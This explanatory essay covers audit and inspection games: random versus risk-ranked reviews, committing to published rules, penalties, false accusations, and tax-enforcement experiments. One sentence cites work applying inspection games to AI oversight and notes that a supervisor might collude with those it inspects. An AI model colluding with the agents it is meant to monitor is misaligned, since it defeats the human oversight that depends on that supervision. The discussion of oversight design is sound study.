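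Estimates of risk are still useful for setting each listing's chance of review. A seller who could gain 30 from cheating needs a 27.8% chance of review to be deterred. If 100 of the 1,000 listings have sellers like this, a 13% chance for every listing won't deter them. Reviewing 28% of those listings and 11.2% of the other 900 would deter everyone and take 129 reviews. A fixed ranking can also work well if it relies on signs of cheating that people can't see or change.

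In an experiment in Rajasthan, India, some police stations held all their drunk-driving checkpoints at the best location, and others rotated them among three locations. Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, found that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25% during a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, apparently because drivers learned where they were and took other roads. The researchers estimated that the best policy would put half of the checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with, even though a ranking by risk would put those roads last.

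### Reviews that find nothing

Under the random rule, the marketplace's reviewers never find an unsafe listing. The probability of harm is therefore zero, so the formula for a single case gives each review a value of zero. But if the reviews stopped, all 100 willing cheats would list unsafe products. If each unsafe listing does 100 of harm, the reviews prevent a loss of 10,000 a day, or about 77 per review.

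This value comes from the rule as a whole. Skipping one review in secret would do no harm, but the cheats would soon return if all the reviews stopped. A manager who judged reviewers by what they caught would conclude that 130 reviews a day were wasted and might well cancel them.

Ticket inspections show the same problem. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines. In his model, the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, which is 5% for a fare of 3 and a fine of 60. Munich's figures were close to the formula. Avenhaus suggests that fines fell short of costs partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors.

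### Committing to a published rule

The temptation to cancel fruitless reviews matters because sellers can anticipate it. Suppose each review costs 4.5 in reviewer time, the marketplace and the sellers choose at the same time, and neither can make a binding promise. If nobody cheats, the marketplace saves money by not reviewing, but then all 100 willing sellers cheat and reviewing becomes worthwhile again.

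In the only stable outcome, the marketplace reviews 11.1% of listings, which makes sellers indifferent between cheating and honesty. Half of the sellers willing to cheat do so, making 5% of listings unsafe. A review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 in harm, which equals its cost.

A marketplace does much better if it can commit to a rule before the sellers choose, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The marketplace publishes the 13% rate but not which listings it will draw for review.

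| Rule | Reviews a day | Unsafe listings | Harm that gets through | Cost of reviews | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| The 130 most expensive listings | 130 | 87 | 8,700 | 585 | 9,285 |
| Random, without commitment | 111 | 50 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Random, with a published commitment | 130 | 0 | 0 | 585 | 585 |

Commitment also changes what a harsher penalty achieves. If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, a 5.6% chance of review is enough to deter sellers, so a committed marketplace can halve its reviews. Without commitment, the marketplace also halves its reviews, but 5% of listings are still unsafe and the total loss is still 5,000, because each side's behaviour in the mixture depends only on the other side's gains and losses. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this result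 paradoxical and objects that it assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise. It instead models populations in which more successful behaviour spreads.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation that chooses the penalty as well as the chance of review. In its example, a hospital checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital commits to a chance of audit for each record and to a level of punishment, and an employee then picks the most attractive violation. Harsher punishment deters more, but the fear it creates can make staff less productive.

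Under the best policy, the hospital doesn't audit records that are already unattractive to misuse. It audits each of the others just often enough that none is more tempting than the rest. For any given punishment, standard methods can compute how often to audit each record. The best punishment is harder to find, because the hospital's results can get worse and then better again as the punishment rises. Blocki and colleagues' algorithm gets as close to the best policy as the user wants.

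They also argue that an audit rule, like a method of encryption, should work even when everyone knows it. Secrecy can weaken deterrence, because people respond to the chance of review they believe they face. If sellers think the marketplace reviews 5% of listings, a true rate of 13% won't deter them any more than 5% would. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes a similar point that hidden audits deter people only to the extent that they expect to be audited.

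A later paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), deals with auditors who can each check only some cases, such as managers who audit only their own staff. If two managers can do one audit each, the audit probabilities of the cases only they can check can add up to at most two.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that audits what many people report about their circumstances, such as applicants for a US benefit limited to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent will do whatever is worst for the agency, which means that sometimes no policy is exactly optimal. In the marketplace, sellers would be indifferent at a review chance of exactly 1/9 and so would cheat, while any higher chance could be lowered slightly and still deter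 them. The practical solution is to set the chance slightly above the threshold. The paper also proves that the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing everyone's reports, if no single report can noticeably change the overall pattern.

Timing matters when people can see reviews happen. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Suppose there is one inspection for ten days, it always catches a violation committed that day, and the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating. The inspector should use it on the first day with a probability of 1/19, on the second with a probability of 1/18 if it is still unused, and so on. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other party obeys the rules for as long as the inspection remains unused. But there is a 47% chance that the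 inspection takes place before the last day, which makes cheating safe on the remaining days. An organisation should therefore avoid letting people see that its reviews for the week have run out.

The marketplace also has to keep its commitment through budget cuts and quiet weeks. It could reserve the reviewers' time in advance and have another department draw the listings. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to AI oversight, notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment but might collude with those under inspection.

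### What tax experiments show

Tax agencies have tested deterrence by choosing at random whom to audit, visit or warn. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, but had no effect on income that employers or banks had already reported. NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the country's low rate of evasion more to these reports from employers and banks than to moral reluctance to cheat.

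How firms are contacted makes a large difference to whether they pay tax. In a US experiment with 12,172 firms, 58.3% of those that were not contacted paid some tax in the following quarter. A visit from a revenue officer raised this share by 12.7 percentage points and a letter by 3.4, according to Boning, Guyton and colleagues in the online appendix to *Heard it through the Grapevine*. A visit had nearly four times the effect of a letter, but a letter costs far less, so letters could still be the better use of a small budget.

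Other experiments measured effects on people the agency had not contacted. An Austrian study used data on more than 500,000 rural households to measure the effect of letters sent to suspected evaders of the television licence fee. Neighbours who received no letter also became more likely to start paying. According to the Hertie School's *Contagious compliance*, the effect on each neighbour was small, but there were so many neighbours that the total was close to the direct effect of the letters, so counting only the households that received letters would have missed almost half of the benefit.

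Businesses influence one another too. In Uganda, the tax agency wrote to randomly chosen firms whose reports of a sale didn't match those of their trading partner. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms corrected 23.8% of these discrepancies, 14 times the rate without letters. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter. The paper's 2024 version reports that the effect extended to transactions the letters didn't mention, including some with other partners.

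Pomeranz's *No Taxation without Information* describes two experiments with over 445,000 firms in Chile. Announcing an audit to a firm made its suppliers more compliant. Warnings had much less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail with another firm. Like the Danish results, this suggests that reviews deter most where no other record would expose a false report.

Spillovers can be small, however. Lediga, Riedel and Strohmaier (2020), in *Tax Enforcement Spillovers*, estimate that an audit of a close neighbour led South African firms to report 0.7% more corporate tax, but only for a short time. They used ordinary tax records instead of a randomised experiment, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result.

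The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people respond to the actual chance of an audit. In Uruguay, letters about audit probabilities and penalties, sent to about 20,000 firms, increased compliance, but not in the way the standard economic model predicts. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* concludes that the letters frightened firms into neglecting the probabilities. In Bulgaria, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz found that announcing a high audit probability raised 50% more additional revenue than moral appeals did. They also tested a deliberately vague probability and concluded that neglect of probabilities played only a minor role. If the Uruguayan pattern is common, raising the chance of review from 11% to 13% may have little effect, even though the model's turning point lies between them.

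These results show that enforcement can change behaviour well beyond the cases an agency checks, but they are weaker evidence for any particular review rate. A letter can make an audit seem likely without any audit taking place, and its effect may fade if the agency doesn't follow up. Tax agencies can also impose penalties that most companies can't.

### Penalties that nobody can impose

If a person gains g from an undetected violation and loses F when caught, and a reviewer's sensitivity is s, the chance of review needed to deter them is

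r = g / (s(g + F)).

The table uses the marketplace's g of 10 and s of 0.9.

| Penalty | Chance of review needed |
|---|---|
| 90 | 11.1% |
| 40 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 55.6% |
| 0 | Reviewing everything isn't enough |

In the last row, the marketplace can only remove the listing. The seller still has a one in ten chance of gaining 10 and nothing to lose, so the seller gains on average by cheating even if reviewers check every listing. A thief who uses someone else's identity may be in this position. Random reviews won't deter such people, and the marketplace does better by ranking cases by how much harm a review would prevent.

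Real penalties vary a lot. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, while a driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll and up to $100 more. By the formula Das and colleagues give, deterrence requires a 10% to 20% chance of detection for the exports and about 5% for a $5 toll.

The required chance of review also depends on how alert reviewers are. When deterrence works, violations become rare, and people often miss rare violations. If the marketplace's reviewers caught only 70% of the unsafe listings they reviewed, the required chance would rise to 14.3%, and sellers who learned of this could profit from cheating despite a 13% review rate.

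### Unknown motives

Organisations rarely know how much people gain from cheating. Suppose the gains of the 100 willing sellers are spread evenly between 0 and 20, instead of all being 10. Reviewing 11.1% of listings then deters half of the sellers, and reviewing 13% deters about 60%. The 19 extra reviews reduce the harm that gets through from 4,500 to about 3,570 a day, or by about 49 per extra review.

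The marketplace would estimate a much lower value from its own records. At a 13% review rate, about 4% of listings are unsafe, so the average review catches harm worth only 3.6 and costs 4.5. An organisation that counts only what its reviewers catch leaves out deterrence and will therefore review too little. To measure deterrence, it has to vary the chance of review between groups or periods, make sure people know about the change, and count the violations in a random sample from each.

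Das and colleagues offer a learning method for agencies that don't know how many people have each set of circumstances. Its average shortfall shrinks towards zero over many rounds. But the agency still has to know what each false report is worth to the person who makes it, which is often harder to find out.

Some harmful cases are unintentional. A seller may not know that a product is unsafe, and a passenger may have left a monthly ticket at home. Penalties do little to prevent such mistakes, so the value of review comes from catching them. Treating every error as an attempt to cheat would punish people unfairly and overstate how well review deters harm.

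### Wrongful accusations

Reviewers also flag some honest people by mistake, and when deterrence works perfectly, everyone they flag is honest. If the marketplace's reviewers have a specificity of 95%, its 130 daily reviews wrongly flag an average of 6.5 honest sellers. Taking 90 from each adds 585 a day to the harm, which is as much as the reviews cost.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest sellers can be penalized too. An honest seller now expects to lose 0.05 × 90 × r, so the chance of review needed to make honesty the better choice rises from 11.1% to 11.7%. With a specificity of 60%, it would be 18.5%. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible and the inspector can't commit, complete compliance is never a stable outcome. An inspector who credibly announces how strict the checks will be can still achieve complete compliance, but with some false alarms.

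The marketplace could require a second reviewer to confirm a violation before it imposes a penalty. If the two reviewers make independent mistakes, the marketplace would wrongly punish about one seller every three days instead of 6.5 a day. The two together would catch only 81% of the unsafe listings reviewed, which raises the required chance of review to 12.4%, so the 13% rate would still be enough. The second reviewer would check only about seven listings a day.

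Wrongful accusations do the most harm where people depend on the decision. Das and colleagues mention the worry that automated fraud checks could cut thousands of people off from benefits they are entitled to. A benefits agency could continue payments until someone has confirmed the fraud, then recover the money where it can.
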